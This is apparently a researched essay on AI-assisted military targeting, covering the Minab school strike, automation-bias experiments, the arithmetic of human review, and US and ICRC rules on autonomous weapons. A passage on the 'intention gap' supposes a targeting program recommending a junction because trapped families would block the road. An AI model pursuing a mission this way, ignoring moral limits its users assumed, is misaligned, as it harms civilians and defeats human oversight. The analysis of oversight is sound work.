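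Bloomberg's account is also difficult to reconcile with CNN's. If the software displayed alerts about old data, staff had some reason to expect them and failed by ignoring them. If it displayed none, staff were relying on a check that did not exist. The alerts may have appeared in a program other than Maven, or only senior officers may have seen them. Bo says such systems can flag the age of data and prompt users to verify it. In her view, failing to set up these functions properly would itself violate the duty to take precautions.

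It is reasonably well established that the target data were outdated and that American forces used Maven for targeting in the war. Unnamed officials say that staff trusted Maven too much. The claim that staff would have found the school without it is an inference, and people who compiled target lists by hand had also left the entry uncorrected for years.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the order for an overwhelming attack had shortened the time for completing the target list. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how they fit an operation's aims. With Maven, much of this work took several minutes.

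Saving this time doesn't have to lead to deaths. If a program assembles a list in five minutes instead of five hours, the staff could spend the rest of the time checking each place on it, or they could use it to add more targets. In Albergotti's article, Shanahan warned of "short-circuiting critical human review", and Albergotti worries about whether reviewers can keep up.

A fast campaign also leaves less time to learn from mistakes. Suppose one in 500 entries on an old target list is wrong. A force that attacks 50 sites a day would hit a wrong one about every ten days, and after the first disaster it might stop to check the remaining entries. If it attacked 1,000 sites on the first day instead, it would hit about two wrong ones, possibly before anyone had understood the first mistake.

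The United States had a military reason for speed, since planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But analysts could have checked the targets in advance without giving up surprise. The school was at a fixed location, and the evidence had been available for about ten years. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare each of 1,000 sites with a recent image and a public map, ten analysts working ten hours a day would finish in five days. More difficult sites would take longer, but former Pentagon staff told ProPublica that planning for a possible campaign against Iran would have started months ahead.

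Centcom's figures do not show how often such errors happened elsewhere. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told senators that Centcom had one active investigation into civilian casualties from more than 13,600 strikes, according to The Contrarian's *Civilian Deaths Still Shadow Precision Warfare*. When senators asked about published reports that the war had damaged 17 healthcare sites and 22 schools, Cooper said Centcom could not confirm them, but acknowledged that it had not investigated the incidents they raised.

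### The staff who were missing

After the Kabul strike of 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to prevent civilian harm. The teams mapped where civilians lived and worked, proposed less dangerous ways to attack, and updated the "no-strike list" of places such as schools and hospitals. They also investigated mistakes so that others could learn from them.

ProPublica reported that about 200 people worked on this at the programme's height, including roughly 30 at a coordinating centre near the Pentagon. Former staff said about 90 percent of the programme was gone by the time of the war. Bloomberg's sources gave the same percentage and said fewer than 20 people remained. Both outlets reported that Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, although ProPublica added that Centcom refilled "a handful" of the positions to help with the Iran campaign. The cuts began in early 2025, well before the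 war.

These figures come from current and former officials, and at least one of the main witnesses, Wes Bryant, lost his job in the cuts. Still, the two investigations broadly agree, and the Defense Department did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also fired the armed forces' top military lawyers a month after taking office. It is not known whether this affected the legal review of the Minab target.

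No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site before the strike. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, so even a fully staffed team would have helped only if commanders had asked it to review the site.

The officials could not say whether the programme would have found the school. Maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013, according to ProPublica, so anyone updating the no-strike list for Minab should have had a good chance of finding it. But the wrong entry survived from 2022 to early 2025, while the programme was active. The teams may have had no reason to examine it, because no attack on Iran was being prepared then. It is also unknown whether the school was already on the no-strike list. If it was, someone failed to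 compare two American lists.

Critics of the programme said that the law and existing targeting procedures already protected civilians, and that extra oversight might make commanders hesitate. Those procedures did not work at Minab. Delaying the strike on one building in a fixed compound by a few days would probably have done the attackers little harm.

### What a machine would have done

An autonomous weapon ordered to destroy whatever stood at the same coordinates would have hit the school too. It would have felt no fear or anger, but neither emotion appears in any account of this mistake. An ethical governor like Arkin's would have blocked the attack only if its data listed the building as a school or its sensors recognised it as one.

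A more capable weapon might have searched the compound with a camera and chosen its own targets. It could have detected the painted walls and the pitch, and turned away if its designers had programmed it to avoid schools. But it might also have relied on the database, which described everything inside the old boundary as military. Most of the children were probably indoors, where a camera above the roof could not have seen them.

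Enforcing the data warnings automatically would have been simpler. If the software had blocked any target with years-old data until a person confirmed it with a recent image, the school would probably have come off the list. According to CNN, people overruled a correct warning, which supports Heller's concern about human overrides. But a person would still have had to look at the recent image, and commanders under pressure might have ordered staff to confirm hundreds of targets without looking.

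Software that compares satellite images already existed. According to Albergotti, reviewers normally looked over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and sent a target for computer analysis if they noticed something odd. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. This process is poorly suited to finding changes that reviewers overlook, because the software checks only the targets they flag. Running the comparison on every target would avoid this.

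The program would also need to start with the images that analysts used when they first classified the building as military. Comparing a 2013 image with one from early 2026 would have shown the new fence, the entrances and the sports field, but starting with a seven-year-old image might have shown almost no change, because the school was already there. Someone would then have to judge which of the many new roofs, roads and walls in Iran mattered.

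Searching public maps and business listings for schools near the coordinates might have worked even better, and would not have required image recognition. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies, but nobody has published how many, or how many errors they missed. The functions also need access to the right records. They could not use the analyst's 2019 note, for example, if it remained in a system that they, like Centcom's officers, could not read.

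## Experiments on people who check a machine

Experiments can show how often people catch a machine's mistakes, which the attacks in Gaza and at Minab do not. Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that people who want a human in the loop have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. Petrov had worked on the warning system he doubted, but most volunteers in experiments know very little about the machine that advises them.

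### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would reverse a simulated decision to kill when a machine disagreed with them. After being reminded that mistakes could kill children, each participant played a drone operator for 12 rounds. Each round, eight grey pictures of places flashed for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

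The robot gave random opinions and disagreed with participants half the time. It told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right in earlier rounds.

| | In the laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
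| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After a disagreement with the robot, the online participants were right less often than if they had tossed a coin. When the robot agreed, nearly everyone kept their answer, so accuracy fell about half as much over all rounds as it did after disagreements. A human-like appearance made little difference. Even when the online robot was a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box, people changed 65.1 percent of the identifications it disputed.

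Participants in the laboratory tended to defer to the robot when they were less sure of their own answer. Those who changed their answer had rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100, while those who kept it had rated theirs at 66. Online participants also thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Following a better adviser when unsure is reasonable, but the participants were wrong to assume that the robot was competent.

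The frequent disagreement was a clue that the robot was unreliable. If a robot were right 90 percent of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated to the participant's, it would disagree in about four of 12 rounds with a participant who was right 72 percent of the time. This one disagreed in about six. Few people would notice the difference in 12 rounds, but a reviewer who handles thousands of proposals might.

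People were also less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". The averages in the table include both kinds of change, so they probably overstate how often the robot persuaded people to fire at someone they had first judged to be a civilian.

### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or completely hidden.

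In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This figure combines right and wrong advice from both kinds of adviser, so it doesn't measure automation bias. About half of the advice must have contradicted the person's first answer. If people rarely changed their answer when the adviser agreed with them, as in the robot experiments, they followed a little under half of the contrary advice. Many had good reason to want help, since the average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing.

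Participants with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Their predicted chance of doing so was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make soldiers trust it more than they should, but the experiment can't confirm this because it did not train anyone.

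Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, where the answer was visible in the picture. After adjusting for differences such as sex, age and practice scores, they estimated that cadets switched to the AI's answer in 8.3 percent of rounds where it was wrong, compared with 18.2 percent for the other group.

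The cadets may have done better because of their training, but they also differed from the public in other ways. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public, and knew more about AI. Researchers also surveyed the public in 2022, three years before the cadets. The statistical adjustment may not have accounted for all of these differences.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44 to 45 percent of rounds. This is weak evidence that cadets distrust good advice. The percentage appears to be a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was wrong. If so, it must include many rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

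Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they want it repeated with sergeants and with officers in mid-career or later. An experienced officer may be more sceptical of a machine than a 22-year-old cadet who has never approved a real attack, or may be more trusting after years with equipment that was nearly always right.

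Soldiers may also trust machines less on moral questions than on what a picture shows. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of robot and human advisers in ethical military decisions, nobody advised by the robot reported following it blindly. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." However, these are self-reports, and people who defer to a machine may not notice that they are doing so.

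### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and online workers. To compare tasks scored in different ways, the paper uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

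On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

The result depended on which of them was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which the same research team used the same set-up for different tasks:

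| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems they analysed, the AI gave its answer and a person then made the final decision, much as an officer approves a target. An article in War on the Rocks argues that having a human in the loop sometimes works less well than having none, and these results support that claim for accuracy.

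A reviewer who refuses too many lawful targets can be inaccurate overall and still stop wrongful attacks. None of the averages separate wrong approvals from wrong refusals, so they cannot show whether a human veto would save civilians.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments had not tested the AI by itself.

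AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update also excluded simple classifiers, so it is more relevant to language models that summarise intelligence than to software that recognises tanks. Still, the similar results suggest that improvements in AI alone have not made people better at judging when to overrule it.

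### What the laboratory leaves out

The participants in these experiments were not under fire or at the end of a night shift. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats. A trained crew might know how often its software had been wrong, ask a colleague or look through another sensor. The advice in both target experiments was wrong about half the time, and an armed force would probably stop using a system that inaccurate. These last two differences may make people look worse in the experiments than they would be in practice.

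In other respects the experiments were easier than real work. Volunteers gave their own answer before they received any advice, whereas an officer with a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people agree with an AI more readily when they see its decision before forming their own. The paper, which is about software agents that carry out tasks on a computer, also describes "approval fatigue", in which users who have to approve one request after another stop reading them. The experiments lasted only ten or 12 rounds, which is too few to produce this fatigue.

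The machine's frequent mistakes may also have kept the volunteers alert. In a 2016 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct targets in a row may be less ready for a mistake than a volunteer whose machine is wrong every other time.

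The aircraft task also tested only one kind of automation bias, following wrong advice. It did not test whether people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. That failure would matter most for software that only warns a crew about civilians near a target.

The time real reviewers have is also disputed. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think it is probably wrong that Lavender's users had only seconds to decide. In their view, the way Israel used the system reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. If so, giving reviewers more time for each name might have helped less than raising the threshold score.

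### The arithmetic of review

The effect of a reviewer depends on how many mistakes he catches and on how having a reviewer changes what commanders do. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose a force observes 500 lawful targets and 9,500 civilians. A machine flags 90 percent of the lawful targets (450) and 2 percent of the civilians (190). If the force attacked everyone the machine flagged, it would wrongly attack 190 civilians.

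Commanders who have a reviewer may accept a looser machine, for example one that flags 5 percent of civilians, because they assume the reviewer will remove the civilians. Such a machine might flag 475 lawful targets instead of 450, but it would also add 285 civilians to the list.

| Machine | Share of false positives the reviewer catches | Civilians flagged | Wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | No reviewer | 190 | 190 |
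| Strict | 80% | 190 | 38 |
| Strict | 10% | 190 | 171 |
| Loose | 80% | 475 | 95 |
| Loose | 60% | 475 | 190 |
| Loose | 10% | 475 | About 428 |

If the reviewer catches less than 60 percent of the loose machine's false positives, there will be more wrongful attacks than with the strict machine and no reviewer.

The general condition uses three quantities. Let *f* be the share of civilians that the machine would flag if nobody reviewed its output, *f*′ the share it flags once there is a reviewer, and *r* the share of flagged civilians whom the reviewer removes. Adding the reviewer reduces wrongful attacks only if

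*f*′(1 − *r*) < *f*

Equivalently, *r* must be greater than 1 − *f*/*f*′, which is 60 percent in the example. If the machine's setting stays the same, *f*′ equals *f*, so catching even one false positive helps.

Commanders may also attack more often because they feel safer with a reviewer. If the force screens *k* times as many people as it otherwise would, the condition becomes *k* × *f*′(1 − *r*) < *f*. If it screens twice as many people, the reviewer has to catch more than half of the strict machine's false positives, or more than 80 percent of the loose machine's.

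Reviewers also refuse some lawful targets. Let *q* be the share of lawful targets that the reviewer refuses. With the strict machine, a reviewer who refuses 10 percent of lawful and unlawful targets alike leaves 171 wrongful attacks and 405 lawful ones. If commanders then look for new targets until they have attacked 450 lawful ones, the number of wrongful attacks returns to 190. The reviewer has slowed the campaign without making it more accurate. With the same machine, a reviewer reduces the number of wrongful attacks per lawful one only if *r* is greater than *q*.

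If commanders do not replace the rejected targets, the 45 lawful targets whom the reviewer spared may go on to kill civilians. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the false positives prevents 152 wrongful attacks. If each attack would have killed one civilian, the review saves lives overall unless those 45 targets kill more than 3.4 civilians each on average. For a reviewer who catches only 10 percent, the limit is about 0.4.

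No experiment has measured *r* for a real targeting team. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, reports a Wharton experiment in which users followed an AI assistant about three-quarters of the time when it was wrong. A reviewer who caught only a quarter of the errors would leave about 143 wrongful attacks with the strict machine and 356 with the loose one.

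### Why people and machines miss the same civilians

A force cannot measure *r* by testing reviewers on ordinary civilians, because the civilians a machine mistakes for fighters are often hard for a person to recognise as civilians too. An example is a man carrying a long tool at dusk in a blurred picture.

Suppose 1,000 of the 9,500 civilians are hard to recognise. The machine wrongly flags 150 of them as fighters, along with 40 of the other 8,500. A reviewer would mistake 34 percent of the hard cases for fighters and 0.5 percent of the others, which is about 4 percent of all civilians. He would miss about 51 of the machine's 190 false positives, nearly all of them hard cases, compared with about 8 if his mistakes were unrelated to the machine's. He would therefore be right about 96 percent of civilians in general, but only 73 percent of those the machine had wrongly flagged.

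This can happen even if the reviewer works carefully and never sees the machine's answer. It is worse when the reviewer and the machine use the same false record, such as the old database entry at Minab. Mitchell and colleagues write that a human in the loop helps only if that person "can independently see into the loop".

Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that reviewers may also become less careful as the machine improves. If the machine flagged only 1 percent of civilians, the list would contain 95 civilians instead of 190. But if the reviewer then caught half of them instead of 80 percent, about 48 would remain, compared with 38 before the improvement. Removing the reviewer would still be a mistake, because all 95 would then be attacked.

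### Checking a target without understanding the model

Some critics think that even an attentive reviewer cannot control a modern AI system, because nobody knows how it reaches its output. Maoz (2026), in *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War* (MIT Technology Review), calls human oversight an illusion for this reason, and the article's summary describes people as "effectively flying blind".

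The News International's *AI warfare* (2026) appears to report the same argument. It uses the term "intention gap" for the difference between what people ask for and how an AI interprets the request. A system might choose a target because attacking it serves the mission, while ignoring a moral limit that its users took for granted. On this view, the danger is that a person approves the action without being able to foresee what the system is trying to achieve.

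Suppose a commander asks a program how to slow an enemy brigade, and it recommends bombing a road junction. An officer correctly confirms that the brigade's trucks use the junction and approves the attack. That check would not reveal whether the program ranked the junction first because fleeing families would be trapped there and block the road.

But the officer can check the target without knowing why the program chose it. She has to know whether the junction is a military objective, who is near it and whether the expected harm is excessive. If she looks for civilians on the road, she can find the families whatever the program's reasons were. A judge can likewise test a witness's statement against a photograph without understanding the witness's brain, and participants could solve the aircraft task by looking at the wings.

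This reply works only when the reviewer has her own evidence. In the hardest aircraft rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so participants could not be sure of the answer. Membership of an armed group is often hidden too. If a program like Lavender marks a man and an officer has no separate intelligence about him, she can only trust the score or reject it.

Opacity also makes it harder for reviewers to know when to doubt a program. If engineers know that it relies on dark clothing to recognise fighters, reviewers can look again at everyone dressed in black. Otherwise they have to check every case equally carefully, which takes much longer. Tests on known cases can partly replace an explanation, since users can trust a radar with a good record even if they do not understand its circuits. But a record from the desert is less useful in a crowded city, where it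 is hard to predict how a model will behave without understanding it.

The argument is therefore strongest against having a person approve hidden judgments and long, complicated plans, and weakest against having them check a plainly visible object. It also does not support removing the person, because ending the checks on targets does not make a machine that nobody understands safer.

### Changes that have helped in tests

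One promising change is to make people think before they accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making users deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI when people planned healthy meals. But Holbrook's own participants had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still gave it up when challenged. Answering first is probably not enough if the person has too little information to be confident.

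The evidence on whether an AI's explanations help people is mixed. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, people gained more from the AI's help, compared with working alone, when it explained its answers. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. An explanation is probably most useful to a targeting officer if it points to something she can check, such as the date of an image.

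Dividing the task between a person and a machine may work better than having the person judge the machine's complete answer. In targeting, for example, software might search thousands of images for recent changes while an analyst finds out who uses a particular building. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI handling different parts of a task did better than people alone, and also better than whichever of the two did best alone. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments of this kind, with a gain too small and uncertain to rule out chance. These are comparisons between different experiments, so something else about the tasks may explain the difference.

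Telling trained people how well a system has been tested can affect how often they change their answers, but it does not necessarily make them more accurate. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. These labels were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so heeding them could not improve accuracy. In practice, such labels would help only if the tests were honest and the test conditions were similar to those in which the system was used.

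More time probably helps too. Gupta reports that a 30-second limit in the Wharton research roughly tripled the odds that users would accept a wrong answer from the AI. If people accepted half of the wrong answers without a limit, for example, tripled odds would mean they accepted three-quarters with it. In the aircraft experiment, people changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and better-hidden features, so the effect of time alone is unclear.

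Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents, teaching them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that maintains their skills. No armed force appears to have published a trial of such measures for targeting. A force could run one by giving rested and tired reviewers a practice target list that includes known civilians, then counting how many of those civilians each group rejects as targets.

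## What the rules would require of the person

An officer who approved every target after 20 seconds would satisfy a law that only required a human in the loop. To protect anyone, a rule has to specify what the person must do, and when. Governments, lawyers and humanitarian bodies such as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) mostly argue about four designs for such a rule.

| Design | What the person does | When | Can the person stop an individual attack? |
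|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every attack | Checks the target, then allows or refuses the attack | Just before the attack | Yes |
| Limits and supervision, as the ICRC proposes | Restricts targets, area and duration, then watches | Before launch and during the mission | Yes, with a working link and enough time |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment", as US Directive 3000.09 has it | Varies with the weapon and the mission | Any time from design to attack | Depends on the weapon |
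| Certification, as Heller proposes | Tests the weapon and decides where forces may use it | Before the weapon enters service | Not necessarily |

### Approving attacks and setting limits

Suppose a force wants to destroy enemy tanks in a valley where farmers drive tractors. If an officer must approve each attack, she sees every vehicle the drone has chosen and may notice that one is a tractor pulling a covered trailer. To do this, she needs a radio link, a clear picture and time to look at it.

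Under the ICRC's design, she might instead allow the drone to attack only tanks, within 20 square kilometres, for half an hour. She is then on the loop, supervising the drone. If jamming cuts the link, she can no longer supervise it, but the limits still apply.

The limits on area and duration work by reducing the number of civilians the weapon encounters. The number of civilian vehicles it can be expected to attack is

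*v* × *A* × *T* × *e*

where *v* is the number of civilian vehicles that pass through each square kilometre per hour, *A* is the area, *T* is the time in hours and *e* is the chance that the weapon mistakes one of them for a tank. Take a *v* of 0.5 and an *e* of one in 1,000. A drone that searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours encounters 500 civilian vehicles and wrongly attacks 0.5 on average. With the officer's limits it encounters five, and the average falls to 0.005.

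But if the tanks were spread evenly over the valley, the drone would also find only a hundredth as many of them. Limits lower the ratio of wrongful attacks to lawful ones only when the officer knows something about where the tanks or the farmers are likely to be, for example that a scout has just seen the tanks in one corner of the valley or that the farmers stay at home after dark. An officer who restricts the search area without such knowledge reduces both kinds of attack in the same proportion.

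A News reports that the ICRC also wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. A drone that hunted armed men would be illegal, however small the area it operated in. The ban would keep some of the hardest decisions away from machines, such as telling a fighter from a farmer who carries a rifle. It would not cover a decision-support system like Lavender.

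### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The current public text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive sets out how a military service can get permission to build and field autonomous weapons. It does not require a human in the loop. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, a phrase it never used. The 2023 text does not use it either.

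A commander can exercise judgment without approving each attack. If he knows that the only radars on a stretch of coast belong to the enemy's air defences, he can launch a weapon that destroys any radar it detects there. His decision may be careful and well informed, even though nobody can call off an individual attack.

The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's operating environment. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a Lieber Institute commentary published at West Point, gives the example of a system that shoots down incoming drones, which may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition over a city. This is sensible, since an operator who has to approve every interception may be too slow to protect anyone. But the vagueness also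 makes the rule hard to break. If 20 seconds turned out to be too little time to check a target, a commander could still say he had considered it appropriate.

The Lieber Institute's commentary also says that, in practice, operators must be able to intervene and override the weapon. The directive's wording is weaker. It requires clear procedures for switching functions off, and its principles for artificial intelligence call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Only "operator-supervised" weapons, one kind of autonomous weapon under the directive, must let a person end an attack in progress.

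Some of the directive's other requirements resemble the ICRC's limits. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get further instructions from the operator. But the directive lets the commander decide the size of the area, and it doesn't prohibit weapons that target people.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that testing is realistic and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. In urgent cases the deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews.

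Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they fire at equipment rather than people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably be exempt, although the shootdowns of 2003 happened during this kind of defense. Exempt weapons must still be tested, and their operators must still be trained.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it usually would not cover software that only proposes targets. An officer could therefore follow the directive while approving a list of targets that nobody had examined.

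### Certifying the weapon

Certification, which Heller prefers, suits a weapon that faces one kind of target and can't wait for approval. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, but testers can spend months showing a system thousands of missiles and friendly aircraft. They can measure how often it confuses the two and reject it if trained operators do better.

Suppose testers overlook a flaw that makes every copy of the weapon attack the wrong object once in every 200 uses. If the force uses it 2,000 times before anyone notices, there will be about ten wrongful attacks. If someone examines every attack and suspends the weapon after the second mistake, there will be only two, after about 400 uses on average. Certification can therefore save many more lives when somebody keeps checking the weapon after it enters service.

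The American directive contains much of what certification would need. It requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could cause failures. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings change substantially. For example, a drone approved for open desert might need another review before a force used it in a town.

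It gives no maximum error rate, though. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never attacking. Every armed force has to accept some risk, but without a published number, outsiders can't tell whether a certified weapon would do better than the soldiers it replaced. Heller's argument for letting machines attack depends on that comparison.

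There is also doubt about how well the Pentagon follows its own standards. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different weapon or tool that uses artificial intelligence. Six said their teams had identified risks in using their system in the field. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

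These principles come from a 2021 memo, which has less force than a directive. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common the gaps are, and some of them were at an early stage. The office that helps staff apply the principles is also short of people. It had permission to hire ten in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled only three positions, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

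### American changes in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg's reporters read the document. According to their report, carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future predicts a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The person would move from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries may require completely autonomous systems.

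This is a forecast and does not itself authorise any weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It says that decisions made with AI require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may describe current practice, but Directive 3000.09 does not require it.

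On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers to its use. It gives the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that. The new version must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The memorandum doesn't specify whether the update should keep the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment.

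It does require AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it when needed. An operator who can stop an attack has this ability. A staff that studies the results the next morning and adjusts the software arguably has it too, but their correction would come too late for anyone the weapon had wrongly attacked.

The new directive was due on 3 September. No updated version appears to be public as of early December, so it is unclear whether the 2023 text still applies. The Pentagon may have issued the new directive without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

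A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the short deadline. In a letter (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He also feared that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into making such an attack, so that an ally would close its bases to American forces. He asked whether the group developing autonomous weapons had any staff assigned to preventing civilian harm.

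The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for drones and robots under a four-star officer, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for its first operations, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. The mission statement that Vincent quotes includes building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, but does not mention civilians or human judgment. Many of these systems could still be remotely piloted, so the command's name doesn't show how autonomous its weapons will be.

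A defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would authorise a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, Section 917 would give it its own budget line, specialist careers and authority over operational testing. The testing authority matters for certification because a command that wants to field weapons quickly has less reason than an outside tester to look for faults that would delay them. Congress would therefore have to make sure that someone independent still checked the results.

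The House has no matching provision, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* calls the prospects in Congress uncertain. The president could create the command anyway, but some of the spending powers Hegseth wants may need a new law. The Pentagon memo says that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers.

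### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, fell out over this issue. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its rules for the military but refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons.

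Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. His position is close to Arkin's call for a moratorium until tests show that the machines are good enough, and it does not rule out ever letting machines decide to kill. His objection could stop applying as the models improve, and people would need an agreed test and error rate to know when that had happened.

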